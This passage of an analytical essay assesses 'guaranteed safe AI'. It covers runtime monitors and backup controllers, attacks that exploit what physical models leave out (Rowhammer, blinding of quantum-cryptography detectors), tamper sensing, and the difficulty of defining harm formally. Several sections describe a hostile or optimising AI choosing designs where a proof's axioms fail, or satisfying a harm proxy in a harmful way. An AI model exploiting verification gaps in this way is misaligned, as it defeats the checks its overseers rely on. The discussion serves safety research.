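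One response is to check the model while the machine runs. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes how to derive a runtime monitor from a verified model, along with a proof that the monitor is correct. Its example is a tank that must not overflow. Let x be the amount of water in litres, m the tank's capacity, and f the net flow into it in litres per second. At least once every d seconds, the controller chooses a new flow from −1, which drains the tank, up to (m − x)/d. At the highest rate, the water just reaches the top after d seconds, so the tank in the model never overflows.

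The safety proof is about every possible run of the model. To get a monitor, Mitsch and Platzer take two successive readings from the real tank and ask whether *at least one* run of the model leads from the first to the second. They give this question to a theorem prover, which simplifies it as far as it can. What remains is a handful of conditions that nobody can prove in advance, because they depend on the readings:

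−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/d  x⁺ = x + f·t  0 ≤ t ≤ d  x ≥ 0  x⁺ ≥ 0

Here x is the old reading, x⁺ is the new one, and t is the time between them. These conditions are the monitor, and a small program can check them almost instantly while the machine runs. Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the tank starts in a safe state and every pair of readings passes, the tank is safe at every reading.

A simpler monitor would just check whether the water is below the top and would raise the alarm only after an overflow. The derived monitor can react as soon as the water stops behaving as the model predicts, which may be long before there is any danger.

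A reading may also reveal a fault too late. Suppose the tank has a capacity of 100 litres, the reading is 98, and the controller acts every four seconds. The rule allows an inflow of 0.5 litres per second. If a faulty valve lets in an extra 0.3 litres per second, 3.2 litres will enter before the next reading and the tank will overflow. If the tank had contained 50 litres, the same fault would have produced a reading of 53.2 instead of 52, and the controller would have had plenty of time to respond.

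Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a prediction monitor, which checks whether the next step would be safe even if the real flow differed from the chosen one by up to a set maximum. If that maximum is 0.3 litres per second, the controller may choose a flow of at most 0.2 litres per second when the water is at 98 litres. The engineers have to supply the maximum. Mitsch and Platzer say that guarantees are impossible without a limit on how far reality can deviate from the model.

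### Faults that a monitor misses

A monitor compares the model with sensor readings, and the readings can be wrong. If the level sensor sticks at 60 litres when the controller has set the flow to zero, the model predicts no change and the readings show none, so every check passes. An inlet valve leaking 0.3 litres per second would then overflow the tank in a little over two minutes without an alarm.

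Because of small errors, real sensors never report exactly x + f·t, so a monitor that required equality would trigger the fallback constantly. Engineers widen the model to allow for normal errors, but a fault smaller than the allowance can then go unnoticed. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to machines whose true state the sensors cannot fully observe.

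The monitor also does not check anything the model leaves out. Mitsch and Platzer give the example of the water's temperature, which can change freely without affecting the result. This is convenient if only overflow matters, but a monitor derived from this model would also not detect poison in drinking water.

Hatfield-Dodds approves of runtime monitoring, but pointed out in reply to Ammann that it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. This is a fair criticism of the word "guaranteed", which suggests more than the mathematics delivers, but it is less damaging to the method. The proof shows that the machine is safe if the model is right, and the monitor partly checks whether the model is right.

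### A trusted backup controller

Detecting a mismatch is useful only if the machine can then do something safe. In the *simplex design*, which control engineers developed in the 1990s, a machine has a high-performing controller that is too complicated to verify and a simple, trusted backup. A switch lets the complicated controller run the machine as long as its commands look safe, and otherwise hands control to the backup. The complicated controller could be a neural network, and nobody would need to prove anything about its weights.

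ModelPlex monitors can operate the switch. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, unlike earlier simplex monitors, they come with a proof of correctness and check the physical part of the model as well as the commands. Another tool, VeriPhy, translates the monitors and the backup into machine code, with a proof for each step. Its developers have tried it on an off-the-shelf robot.

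The switch must happen while the backup can still save the machine, and choosing that moment requires a physical model. A robot cart moving at 2 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 2 metres per second every second, needs 1 metre to stop. On a wet floor that halves the braking, it needs 2 metres. If the engineers measured the brakes only on a dry floor, even a perfectly verified backup will start braking 1 metre too late on a wet one. Aircraft face the same problem in the 11,524 encounters that no ACAS X advisory could resolve.

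Some machines also have no safe state to fall back to. A cart can stop, but an airliner has to keep flying, and a ventilator has to keep its patient breathing.

### Whether engineering models belong at Level 4

Dalrymple and colleagues write that hand-built world models would be at Level 4 or 5 where engineers can make adequate ones, as they have for some aircraft and self-driving cars. This seems too generous by their own definitions. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of fundamental physics, and Level 5 requires a specification that holds in every possible world. The ACAS X model meets neither requirement. Its equations of motion hold in every possible world because they are definitions, but its five-second assumption about the pilot could be false.

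Level 3, which calls for models that human experts have fully audited, is a better fit. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the levels by safety, and they say that manual modelling probably gives the best understanding of a model's assumptions and of where it applies. They may therefore have meant that a careful hand-built model offers as much safety as a derived one. That claim would be reasonable, but it would weaken the case for Level 4. If engineers can get the same safety by auditing a model, they have less reason to attempt the very difficult task of deriving it from physics.

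### What a derivation would add

A derivation could let engineers predict what happens in conditions they haven't tested. For example, one ACAS X assumption is that an aircraft can accelerate upward at g/4. The greatest lift a wing can produce grows roughly with the square of airspeed, and at the stall speed it equals the aircraft's weight. Accelerating upward at g/4 requires lift of 1.25 times the weight, so the aircraft must be flying at least √1.25, or about 1.12, times its stall speed. An engineer can use this to find out when the assumption fails, without a test flight for every combination of weight and speed.

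This derivation stops at fluid mechanics, though. The square law becomes inaccurate near the speed of sound, and the stall speed comes from flight tests. Extending the derivation down to electrons and nuclei would in principle give a proven margin of error, but wind tunnels already give a good estimate of that margin for ordinary wings.

Derivation can also expose assumptions that conflict or make no physical sense. The ACAS X formula rejects certain advisories to climb when the other aircraft is well above and exactly at the edge of the near-collision zone, even though the two are moving apart. Jeannin and colleagues explain that a near-collision there would require the pilot's aircraft to have infinite upward acceleration. An acceleration limit based on the aircraft's strength would remove this false alarm.

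Conflicts between models are more dangerous. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) warns that an AI system's components, simulator, runtime monitor and safety case may each rest on a different idea of uncertainty or of the system's operating limits. If engineers had to derive all of these from one shared description, a proof checker could catch many contradictions. That description could be a single audited engineering model and would not have to be fundamental physics.

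A third benefit would be fewer experiments. Engineers have long used theory to reduce testing. For example, fluid theory shows when the flow around a small model matches the flow around a full-sized wing, so one series of wind-tunnel tests can cover many sizes. Deriving models from particle physics would save few experiments on steel or ordinary wings, which people have tested for more than a century. It might save many on new materials and devices, which have no such record, and an advanced AI could design many of those. But physicists also find it hardest to bound their errors without measurements in these cases.

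### Bridges, design rules and estimates

Omohundro responds to doubts about modelling by arguing that every branch of engineering already has its own formal models and rules for safe design. Semiconductor engineers, for instance, follow design rules that give strong assurance that a chip will behave as intended.

Bridges are his best-known example. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, while the rate is now below 0.4 per cent per decade. They credit a deeper theoretical understanding of civil engineering. Better steel and regular inspection must have helped too. Engineers achieved this improvement with classical mechanics and measured material strengths.

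In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, Ammann said that engineers can now put the chance of a particular bridge collapsing within ten years at less than one in a million, provided the load stays below a stated limit. She meant the figure as an illustration, but it is 4,000 times lower than the 0.4 per cent that Dalrymple and colleagues cite as an upper limit for real bridges. Much of a gap like this can come from the condition on load. Floods wash away foundations, ships hit piers, and overweight lorries cross in spite of the signs. A calculation that assumes none of this will happen can be correct and still be a poor guide to how often bridges fall down.

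Dickson replied to Omohundro that engineering of this kind yields estimates, not guarantees. He is right about the inputs. A steel's rated strength is a statistical summary of samples that broke in a testing machine, and a five-second delay is a judgement about pilots. But an estimate can support a limited guarantee. If a bridge's beam needs to hold 10 tonnes and the weakest of many samples held 40, an engineer can prove that the bridge stands as long as the beam can hold more than 10 tonnes. The beam could still be weaker than that, but the large margin makes this unlikely. The margin protects against ordinary variation but not against somebody who deliberately weakens the beam.

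### Whether a world model only moves the problem

Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model has "just moved" the problem of safety, and would rather ask directly what could go wrong. In the case of ACAS X, moving the problem was worthwhile. The theorem reduced the hard question of whether the system is safe to a short list of questions that are much easier to investigate, such as whether pilots respond within five seconds and how often the other aircraft turns. It also exposed advisories that deserved a second look. Anyone who doubts the result knows which assumption to challenge.

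The list was short because it covered only two aircraft, one kind of harm and less than a minute of flight. Nobody knows how to write such a list for an AI that writes software, advises companies and talks to millions of people, and moving the problem into a world model might not make it any smaller. The direct approach also catches things that a proof can't. For example, a theorem that assumes pilots obey the machine would not have led anyone to ask what happens when a controller contradicts it.

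Ammann largely accepts this limit. She recommends the approach for well-understood domains that chaos does not dominate. Her examples of present or near-future uses are passenger aviation, railways and self-driving vehicles. Aviation qualifies even though the weather is chaotic, because an encounter ends long before forecast errors matter and pilots correct for gusts. In the same interview, her co-author Ben Goldhaber describes guarantees for "a specific narrow area", such as a power network where an AI proposes plans and a verifier checks that they stay within set tolerances.

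### Demonstrations up to late 2026

In early 2025, Hatfield-Dodds called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project. A defender replied that the proposal was less than a year old and that ARIA and others were already funding many projects that should serve as tests.

The largest effort, the UK's Safeguarded AI programme, has since switched from specialised AI systems to mathematical tools, and it now puts cybersecurity ahead of physical systems. This order makes sense because a program's code is already an exact description of what the program should do, so premise 4 is much easier to satisfy for software than for a transformer or an insulin pump. But the programme has therefore put off the physical demonstrations that would test the premise properly.

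The existing physical examples come mostly from older work in control engineering. They include the surgical robot, ACAS X and the robot that ran VeriPhy's code, all of which use handwritten models. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a complete machine with a safety proof that starts from fundamental physics.

Many AI developers instead train neural networks to predict what will happen next in a scene. These networks, also called world models, belong at Level 1 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale. Researchers showed in 2026 that such models can produce video that looks right but is physically wrong. In their tests, they kept the visible scene the same and varied its hidden physical properties. Existing models mispredicted the results of actions, recommended actions that could not work and could certify unsafe behaviour as safe. The researchers recommend using the simplest physical model that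 can answer the question, and combining learned parts with explicit equations where necessary.

Zou similarly distinguishes predicting what is likely from working out what would happen if someone changed the conditions. A network may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but a safety engineer needs to know what happens to a particular vehicle when fog reduces the range of its sensors, and when it should stop.

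Two identical cardboard boxes, one full of pillows and the other full of bricks, look the same on camera. A network given only images of them at rest has no basis for predicting which one a robot can push, but an engineer would weigh them to find out.

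## Attacks through what the physical model leaves out

An engineer who weighs the two boxes can rely on the result until someone swaps them. Most safety margins in engineering protect against accidents, but an adversary can look for a case they don't cover.

Suppose a device fails on one in a trillion of its possible inputs, and its designers treat it as if it always worked. If it receives one random input per second, it will run for about 32,000 years on average before it fails. An attacker with a copy of the device who can try a million inputs per second will find one that makes it fail in about 12 days on average, or sooner if she understands the mechanism. She can then use that input at any time on every device of the same design. An error rate of one in a trillion is therefore little assurance of safety unless we also know who chooses the inputs.

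### Bridge rules in hostile hands

Habryka is talking about this kind of search when he claims that he could follow modern design principles and still design a bridge to collapse. Design rules cover the loads and failures that engineers have learned to worry about. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State was strong enough for steady wind pressure, but in 1940 it twisted itself apart in a wind of about 65 kilometres per hour. The rules of the time did not account for the way wind can amplify the motion of a flexible deck. A hostile designer would deliberately search for a gap like the one the bridge's designers missed, and would need to find only one.

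The same problem affects a central part of Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, in which an untrusted AI may supply both a design and a proof that the design is safe. A proof checker can confirm the logic, but it can't detect whether the AI chose this design because it is one of the few for which the physical axioms are wrong. If one in a million provably safe designs has such a fault, an honest designer has about a one-in-a-million chance of choosing a faulty one, but a hostile designer who can find them will choose one every time.

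Even an AI with no hostile aim could choose such designs. If it searches for the cheapest bridge that passes, and the strength formula overestimates the strength of some unusual shape, that shape will seem like good value. Customers could protect themselves by accepting only familiar types of design, for which the formulas have a long record, but they would lose many of the new designs that make AI useful to them.

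### Rowhammer

The main memory of most computers is DRAM, which stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The capacitors leak, so the computer restores the charge in every row at least once every 64 milliseconds. Programmers ignore this and treat memory as a list of numbered boxes, where reading one box changes nothing. Proofs about software, including the proof of the seL4 operating system kernel, assume this model.

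Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, broke the model with a short program that only read from memory and needed no special privileges. Repeatedly opening the same row makes the cells in nearby rows leak faster, until some of their bits flip. Security researchers call this effect *Rowhammer*. As few as 139,000 openings, which take about 7 milliseconds, could cause an error. Kim and colleagues produced errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, including all those made in 2012 and 2013.

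Manufacturers had known since the first commercial DRAM chip that cells could disturb each other, and they screened their products for it. The failure hardly ever happens by chance, because processors keep recently used data in a separate, faster memory, so ordinary programs seldom open one row of cells often enough to cause it. But an attacker can trigger it in a fraction of a second.

Manufacturers responded with circuits that watch for heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early. These circuits track only some of the rows, and attackers have repeatedly found access patterns that escape them. In *Phoenix* (2026), Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues report bit flips on all 15 DDR5 (current-generation memory) devices they tested. They used the flips to take full control of a standard computer in as little as 109 seconds. All 15 devices came from SK Hynix, according to SecurityWeek, so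 the test doesn't show how well other manufacturers' chips would resist. SecurityWeek also reports that researchers in Toronto demonstrated practical Rowhammer attacks in 2025 on graphics processors, the type of chip that runs most AI.

Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes per-row activation counting, a stronger defence. The memory counts how often each row opens and, if a count gets too high, signals that it needs time to refresh the neighbouring rows. The standard is complete and upcoming memory will support it, but current DDR5 systems do not.

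A simplified version of this defence has a short proof. Suppose a row can withstand T openings of its neighbours between refreshes, and the memory always refreshes the row before either neighbour has opened T/2 times. The row has two neighbours, so they open fewer than T times in total between refreshes, and the row's bits don't flip. The proof covers every pattern of openings, so an attacker can't get around it with a cleverer one.

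The proof assumes that only adjacent rows matter. Earlier research had already shown that rows two places away can contribute. *ColumnDisturb* (Yüksel, Olgun and colleagues, 2025) then reported an effect that travels along the chip's columns, so opening one row can disturb cells in up to 3,072 others. The effect appeared in chips from all three major manufacturers, and in one module it flipped bits within the normal refresh period. *ColumnKeeper* (2026), which proposes defences against it, notes that earlier work concentrated on row-based effects.

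The proof also treats every opening of a row as equally harmful, but a row that stays open for a long time can flip bits in neighbouring rows after far fewer openings, an effect known as RowPress.

Finally, someone has to know the threshold T. *Variable Read Disturbance* (Olgun, Bostancı and colleagues, 2025) measured the threshold of individual rows 100,000 times and found that it changes unpredictably. In one case the lowest value appeared only after 94,467 measurements. Testing every row in one bank of memory that many times would take about 29 days, and the tester still wouldn't know whether more measurements would find a lower value.

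A designer can add a safety margin by setting T below the lowest measured value. Olgun and colleagues estimate that one existing defence slows a computer by 5.9 per cent with a 10 per cent margin and by 45 per cent with a 50 per cent margin. They suggest combining a margin of more than 10 per cent with error-correcting codes, which repair small numbers of flipped bits, but say they can't guarantee that this would stop every error.

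Counting can also create a new weakness. When a count gets too high, the memory pauses to refresh the neighbours, and another program on the same computer may detect the delay. *When Mitigations Backfire* (2025) describes attacks that extract information from such timing. A proof that bits never flip doesn't rule out these attacks.

### A formal model of a memory chip

Omohundro discussed Rowhammer in 2024 and called the existing fixes "fairly hacky". He expected a full solution to need a formal model that includes the chip's electromagnetic and material physics. Engineers could use the model to prove which access patterns are dangerous, then automatically translate software into equivalent programs that never produce them.

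*Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) gives an idea of what such a model would have to contain. It compares detailed simulations of memory cells with tests on real chips. The best earlier simulation predicted that repeatedly opening the rows on both sides of a target row would turn 1s in that row into 0s and suppress the opposite change. Real chips show both changes, and the change from 0 to 1 starts after fewer openings than the change from 1 to 0.

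The new simulations match the chips better because they place the control wires of the neighbouring rows at different distances from the cell and include *charge traps*, defects in the silicon that capture electrons and release them later. A trap near one wire makes a 1 more likely to become a 0, and a trap near the other has the opposite effect. For rows that stay open a long time, the results depend on how many traps of another kind lie deeper in the silicon. Electrical interference between the wires also affects the results.

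This requires facts about defects in individual cells, not new fundamental physics. A 16-gigabit chip has about 17 billion cells, and nobody could map every trap in them, so a sound model would have to allow for the worst arrangement of traps that any cell might contain. If engineers underestimate that worst case, the proof fails for a few cells, and an attacker will look for those cells. But if they overestimate it, the model allows any cell to fail after a handful of openings, which makes the guarantee vacuous.

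The limit has to come from testing manufactured chips. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* reports that nobody has yet directly compared trap densities on the two sides of the cell, and says that testing real chips "remains critical". Manufacturers are best placed to do this because they know the layout, but factory tests last seconds or minutes, not 29 days. *DiscoRD* (Olgun, Bostancı and colleagues, 2026) explains that manufacturers also don't disclose their chips' thresholds, so computer designers have to find them by testing.

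*DiscoRD* offers a less demanding method, based on tests of 212 chips. It measures the lowest threshold once, then estimates how often errors will get past the defences. With a simple error-correcting code alone, the worst module would have an uncorrectable error about every 19 months. Checking the memory every few days and giving a large extra margin to rows that have already failed would lengthen that interval to about 2,100 years. These are statistical estimates, and an attacker may be able to create conditions that the tests didn't include.

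Omohundro's software translator must also know which addresses lie next to each other on the chip, but manufacturers rearrange them internally. And it must process every program that shares the memory, since a single untranslated program could attack the rest. Provably compliant hardware could enforce this by running only translated programs.

The formal model could be most useful during chip design. Designers could prove that a cell with wider spacing tolerates any trap arrangement within a generous limit, and the factory could then test whether its chips stay within that limit. This guarantee would be much better than the current patches, but it would still depend on the tests.

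### Quantum key distribution

In *quantum key distribution*, two people create a shared secret key by exchanging photons, or particles of light. In the simplest version, the sender encodes each bit in a single photon and chooses at random between two encodings. An eavesdropper has to guess the encoding to read the photon. If she guesses wrong, which happens half the time, she disturbs the photon, and the receiver gets the wrong bit in half of those cases. Reading every photon would therefore cause errors in a quarter of the bits. The sender and receiver compare a sample of their bits and discard the key if they find too many errors.

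Physicists have proved from quantum mechanics that such a key is secret, however much computing power the eavesdropper has. Few other technologies come as close to what advocates of provable safety want. But the proofs assume a model of the equipment in which a detector responds to single photons in a specified way.

*Hacking commercial quantum cryptography systems by tailored bright illumination* (2010) showed that bright light could turn the detectors in two commercial systems into ordinary light meters, which an outsider could control completely. An eavesdropper who decides when each detector clicks can copy the key without causing the errors that would expose her. The detectors no longer matched the model in the proof, although quantum mechanics held throughout.

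A manufacturer can add a sensor for bright light, but such fixes protect only against known attacks. Researchers are still finding new ones, such as the one in *Energy-time attack on detectors in quantum key distribution* (2026).

### Keys from untrusted devices

*Device-independent* quantum key distribution removes most assumptions about the equipment. The sender and receiver each treat their device as a sealed box. In each round, they each give their box one of two inputs, chosen at random, and the box outputs +1 or −1.

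Suppose the answers were settled in advance. Let the first box's answers to its two questions be a₀ and a₁, and the second box's be b₀ and b₁. Then

a₀b₀ + a₀b₁ + a₁b₀ − a₁b₁ = a₀(b₀ + b₁) + a₁(b₀ − b₁)

Since b₀ and b₁ are each +1 or −1, one of the brackets on the right is zero and the other is +2 or −2. So the total is always +2 or −2, and its average over many rounds, called S, can't exceed 2. This limit is a *Bell inequality*. Quantum mechanics allows S to reach 2√2, or about 2.83, if the boxes share entangled particles, whose measurement results can be linked more closely than any answers settled in advance.

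An eavesdropper can know every answer beforehand only if the answers are already settled, in which case S is at most 2. If the users measure a higher value, she can't know every answer, and the closer S comes to 2.83, the less she can know. The users can conclude this without knowing what is inside the boxes.

The boxes must share high-quality entanglement and detect it reliably, which gets harder with distance. Lu, Yang and colleagues linked two rubidium atoms with long spools of optical fibre in *Device-independent quantum key distribution over 100 km with single atoms* (2026). The table compares their results with earlier ones. A "long-run rate" is the rate the users would approach if they ran the equipment indefinitely.

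| Experiment | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trapped ions, 2022 | 3.5 metres | Secure key from a run of finite length |
| Single atoms and, separately, entangled photons, 2022 | Several hundred metres | Long-run rate above zero |
| Lu and colleagues | 11 kilometres | 0.112 secret bits per entangled pair of atoms, from a run of finite length |
| Lu and colleagues | 100 kilometres | Long-run rate above zero |

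At 11 kilometres, Lu and colleagues measured an S of 2.612 ± 0.031. They ran the experiment for 26 days and estimate that the data would yield about 135,000 secret bits (17 kilobytes), or 0.06 bits per second. Ordinary quantum key distribution has exceeded a million bits per second over similar distances.

Some assumptions remain. The users must choose their questions at random and trust the computers that process the key. They also need a way to authenticate their messages, because otherwise an impostor could pose as each user to the other.

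Security requires above all that nothing secret leaks from either user's laboratory. A box that stored the key and transmitted it later could still produce a high S. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, an atom gives off light when the equipment reads its state, and this light could have carried the result out through the fibre. They used filters that let through less than a ten-millionth of the light. Both atoms were in the same laboratory, and the measurements were too slow to rule out a light-speed signal between the atoms, so the security argument must assume that there was none.

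The protocol is a success for the approach because it replaces a detailed model of a detector with a short list of conditions. But one of those conditions is that the room is sealed, and someone has to examine the room to establish that.

### Sensing every intrusion

Tegmark and Omohundro's answer to physical attack is to make sealing part of the proof. Designers would specify a class of attackers, give the hardware sensors for every physically possible intrusion, and have it erase its secret keys as soon as a sensor detects one. The designers would then have to prove that

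for every action *x* in the class, t_erase(*x*) < t_leak(*x*)

Here t_erase is when the hardware finishes erasing its keys, and t_leak is when the attacker learns one. If an action never reveals a key, t_leak is infinite, so an intrusion too weak to trigger a sensor is acceptable if it is also too weak to extract a key.

There are infinitely many possible actions, since a drill can enter at any point, angle and speed. Physics helps reduce them to a finite problem. Anything that reaches the chip from outside must arrive as matter, as an electromagnetic field such as light or radio waves, or through gravity, because experiments show that any unknown force between ordinary objects is extremely weak. The designers can set limits on energy and time, then divide each remaining range of frequencies, intensities and positions into cells, as in the proof about the heated tank. Proving a bound for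 each cell covers every action in the class, but the bounds depend on a sound model of how the chip and its sensors respond.

Some attacks give the sensors nothing to detect. A chip emits faint radio waves as it works, and an antenna across the room can pick them up without noticeably disturbing the chip. Designers have to block such signals and prove that too little gets out to reveal a key.

Other attacks use inputs that a device must accept in order to work. Attackers took control of the quantum detectors by sending light through the optical fibre, and Rowhammer uses ordinary memory reads. In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton, researchers at Cambridge, extracted keys from an IBM security module by sending it commands that it was designed to accept. The module's sensors were designed to detect physical intrusion. A proof that a device was secure against drilling and X-rays would not have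 covered any of these attacks.

Rowhammer also shows that describing the attacker correctly isn't enough. Before 2014, a designer might have specified attackers who can only run ordinary programs and read their own memory. Kim and colleagues' program does only that, so the designer's mistake would have been in the model of what reading does to the chip. Even a correct model of today's physics isn't enough if an attacker can discover and exploit new physics, which is why Ammann excludes AI that can do so.

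Erasing keys also has drawbacks. Suppose a data-centre company has 100,000 chips with ten sensors each, and each sensor gives a false alarm once a century on average. The company will lose the keys of about 27 chips a day. If the designers make the sensors less sensitive, more intrusions may go unnoticed. An attacker who only wants to shut down a hospital or a power network can also do so by setting off the sensors on purpose, since the chips will then erase their keys.

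Makers of bank security modules already combine sensors with key erasure. The highest level of FIPS 140, the US government standard for such modules, requires a "very high probability" of detecting penetration from any direction. That goal is more modest than Tegmark and Omohundro's, but engineers can test it, and it seems to better describe what tamper sensing can currently provide.

### Gödel's theorem and missing proofs

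Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that a missing proof implies a vulnerability rests on Gödel's completeness theorem. If the axioms don't prove that nobody can extract the key, the theorem guarantees a mathematical structure that satisfies all the axioms and in which somebody extracts it.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't guarantee that the structure it provides resembles the real world. Suppose the axioms describe a lock that opens only when someone enters the right four-digit code, but don't include the code. Nobody can prove from them that 0000 fails, so the theorem provides a structure in which 0000 works, namely a lock whose code is 0000. If the real lock's code is 7391, an attacker who enters 0000 won't open it.

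The structure may even be impossible to build. For example, a safe could be controlled by a program that searches for a contradiction in the usual axioms of arithmetic and opens the door if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the door stays shut forever. But Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that those axioms can't prove their own consistency, so they can't prove that the door stays shut either. The completeness theorem therefore guarantees a structure that satisfies the axioms and in which the door opens. In that structure, the door opens after a "number" of steps that is larger than every ordinary number (1, 2, 3 and so on), so a real safe could never reach that step.

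A time limit removes this second problem, since a verifier can then, in principle, check every step. The problem with the lock remains, because the axioms in a practical model of a physical device always leave something out.

The argument works better as advice. When a proof fails, some verification programs display a structure that violates the property. An engineer can then judge whether the structure represents a real attack or results from a missing axiom, such as one specifying the lock's code. If nobody can tell, it is sensible to assume that a capable attacker could exploit the violation.

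The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a proof protects a machine only if the machine satisfies the axioms. In 2013 a programmer could have used the usual description of memory as numbered boxes to prove that no program on a computer could alter another's data. Kim and colleagues tested memory modules from that year, and every one violated that description.

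## Expressing people and harm in physical terms

A proof can describe a machine correctly and still fail to protect people if they can get hurt in states it doesn't forbid. Premise 5 is that the model's vocabulary can define the outcome to be avoided. The Core Theory describes the world as fields with values at each point in space. It has no term for "person", "injury" or "consent", so a proof about harm needs a rule for which physical states count as harm.

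### Why physics does not supply the rule

In December 2013, doctors in California declared a 13-year-old girl, Jahi McMath, dead because her brain had stopped working, although a ventilator kept her heart beating. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where doctors can't declare death on those grounds if doing so would violate the patient's religious beliefs. She was legally alive there until 2018, and she has two death certificates, dated more than four years apart. Neurologists later disagreed about the condition of her brain. Better measurements could in principle have settled that disagreement, but not which definition of death to use.

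A doctor can easily recognise a broken leg, but an astronomical number of arrangements of atoms are broken legs, and they share no simple property that a physicist could write down. Consent is even harder to express in physical terms, because a surgeon and an attacker can leave the same wound. The difference lies in what the patient agreed to beforehand and how well she understood it. If everyday life supervenes on the Core Theory, the particles fix all of that history, but people still have to decide which kinds of agreement make a cut acceptable.

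Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, list "happiness", "humans" and "being alive" among the concepts that would be hard to ground in fundamental physics even if people could fully specify how physical systems work. They also warn against making harm a basic term of the model. In their extreme example, an AI has two actions labelled "help" and "harm". Proving that this AI never chooses "harm" would be easy but useless, because the model leaves out everything that makes a real action harmful.

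### Formal definitions of harm

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm mathematically, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simplified version in an appendix. The modeller assigns each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses a default utility representing what is normal in the situation. An action harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than the default and an alternative action would have led to a better outcome.

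Suppose a surgeon amputates an infected leg, and a modeller assigns a utility of 1 to full recovery, 0.6 to losing the leg and 0 to dying, with a default of 1. If the only alternative was to let the patient die, the surgeon did no harm. If an antibiotic would have saved the leg, the amputation was harmful. But if the modeller lowers the default to 0.5, because patients with such infections usually do badly, the amputation is harmless even though the antibiotic was available. Science can help establish whether the antibiotic would have worked, but the modeller has to choose the utilities and the default.

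Researchers also disagree about the form a definition of harm should take. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) describes a rival account, in which a decision harms a person if she would have been better off without it. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) argues that the definition by Beckers and colleagues is too permissive, because an action can cause a bad outcome without being harmful.

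Measuring harm to several people involves a further choice. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) points out that someone who knows the harm to each individual still has to work out the total. In *What is Harm?*, Young (2025) gives the example of a hospital that can treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries. Suppose that going untreated does 0.3 units of harm to each of the five and 0.9 to the one. Treating the five minimises the total harm, but treating the one minimises the worst harm to any individual.

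Young offers a theorem to show that harm cannot be completely specified. Let O be the true answer to whether a case is harmful, and let S be the specification. The entropy H(O) measures how uncertain the answer is, and the mutual information I(O;S) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. The theorem states that I(O;S) is always less than H(O), because harm is external to the specification and so contains information it lacks.

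That reasoning is circular. Information theory guarantees only that I(O;S) is no greater than H(O), and the two are equal if the specification settles every case. Young's examples make a better argument, because if thoughtful people disagree about whom to treat, there may be no single true answer for a specification to match.

An incomplete specification can be good enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that whether an omission is dangerous depends on the task, the environment and the actions available. The specification for a lift can ignore libel because a lift can't libel anyone. A designer might also forbid everything that any definition counts as harm. This works for a machine that can simply stop, but it would prevent a surgical robot from amputating a limb, even to save the patient's life.

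### Limits on force

Engineers often use something a sensor can measure as a proxy for harm. Suppose a robot that helps patients out of bed must never press on anyone with a force above 150 newtons, about the weight of 15 kilograms. An engineer could prove this for a suitable model of the robot. But 150 newtons spread over a forearm is only a firm push, while a few newtons on the tip of a needle will pierce the skin. The robot could also stay within the limit while pinning a patient down at 140 newtons for an hour or leaving her on the floor.

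Adding limits on pressure and duration would help. But Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a stand-in that tracks harm well in normal situations may stop doing so when a system optimises for it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Nearly all the ways a nurse would lift a patient using less than 150 newtons are gentle. A robot trained to get patients up as fast as possible searches a much wider range of movements, and the fastest one within the limit may twist the patient's shoulder. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to find cases where two proposed specifications disagree, which people could then judge. This would expose many bad stand-ins, though it can't show that none remain.

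### Outcomes that are already physical

An engineer can instead guarantee only a physical outcome, such as that a surgical tool stays out of a forbidden zone or that the water in a tank stays below 70 °C. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, proposes hardware that limits a robot's speed, force and reach regardless of what its software does, much as a circuit breaker responds only to current.

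People still have to choose the quantity and the limit, and both choices require biology. A whole-body dose of about 4 joules of gamma radiation per kilogram kills roughly half the people who receive it without treatment. It warms the body by only about a thousandth of a degree, so a limit on body temperature would give no protection. The sievert, the usual unit for radiation safety, is only partly physical. To calculate a dose in sieverts, physicists multiply the absorbed energy per kilogram by factors that a committee chose from biological evidence, such as 20 for alpha particles, which do more damage than gamma rays of the same energy.

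This option makes it clear what is promised, since anyone can see that a limit on dose does not cover burns. It suits machines that can hurt people in only a few physical ways, but it offers little protection against bad advice, which reaches people as physically harmless sound or light.

### Learned definitions

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from 0 to 7, separate from their scale for world models. A Level 7 specification would cover everything people might want in every context. At Level 4, the specification is a logical formula that contains neural networks, which provide "learned bindings of certain human concepts to real physical states". The formula might require that no person is ever injured, and a network trained on examples would classify states by whether they contain an injured person.

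A neural network trained on examples can recognise many kinds of injury that no engineer would think to list. But the verifier would prove only that the network detects no injury in any state the physical model allows. If all the injured people in the training examples were lying down, the network might have learned to detect lying down, and a robot could satisfy the specification by propping injured people up.

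More varied examples would correct that mistake, but others could remain. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most sources of data about people's preferences are consistent with several different sets of preferences, even with unlimited data. Engineers don't have to write out the rule if a system learns it from examples, but people still have to choose the rule, including how to label borderline cases.

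### Translating a goal into a new model

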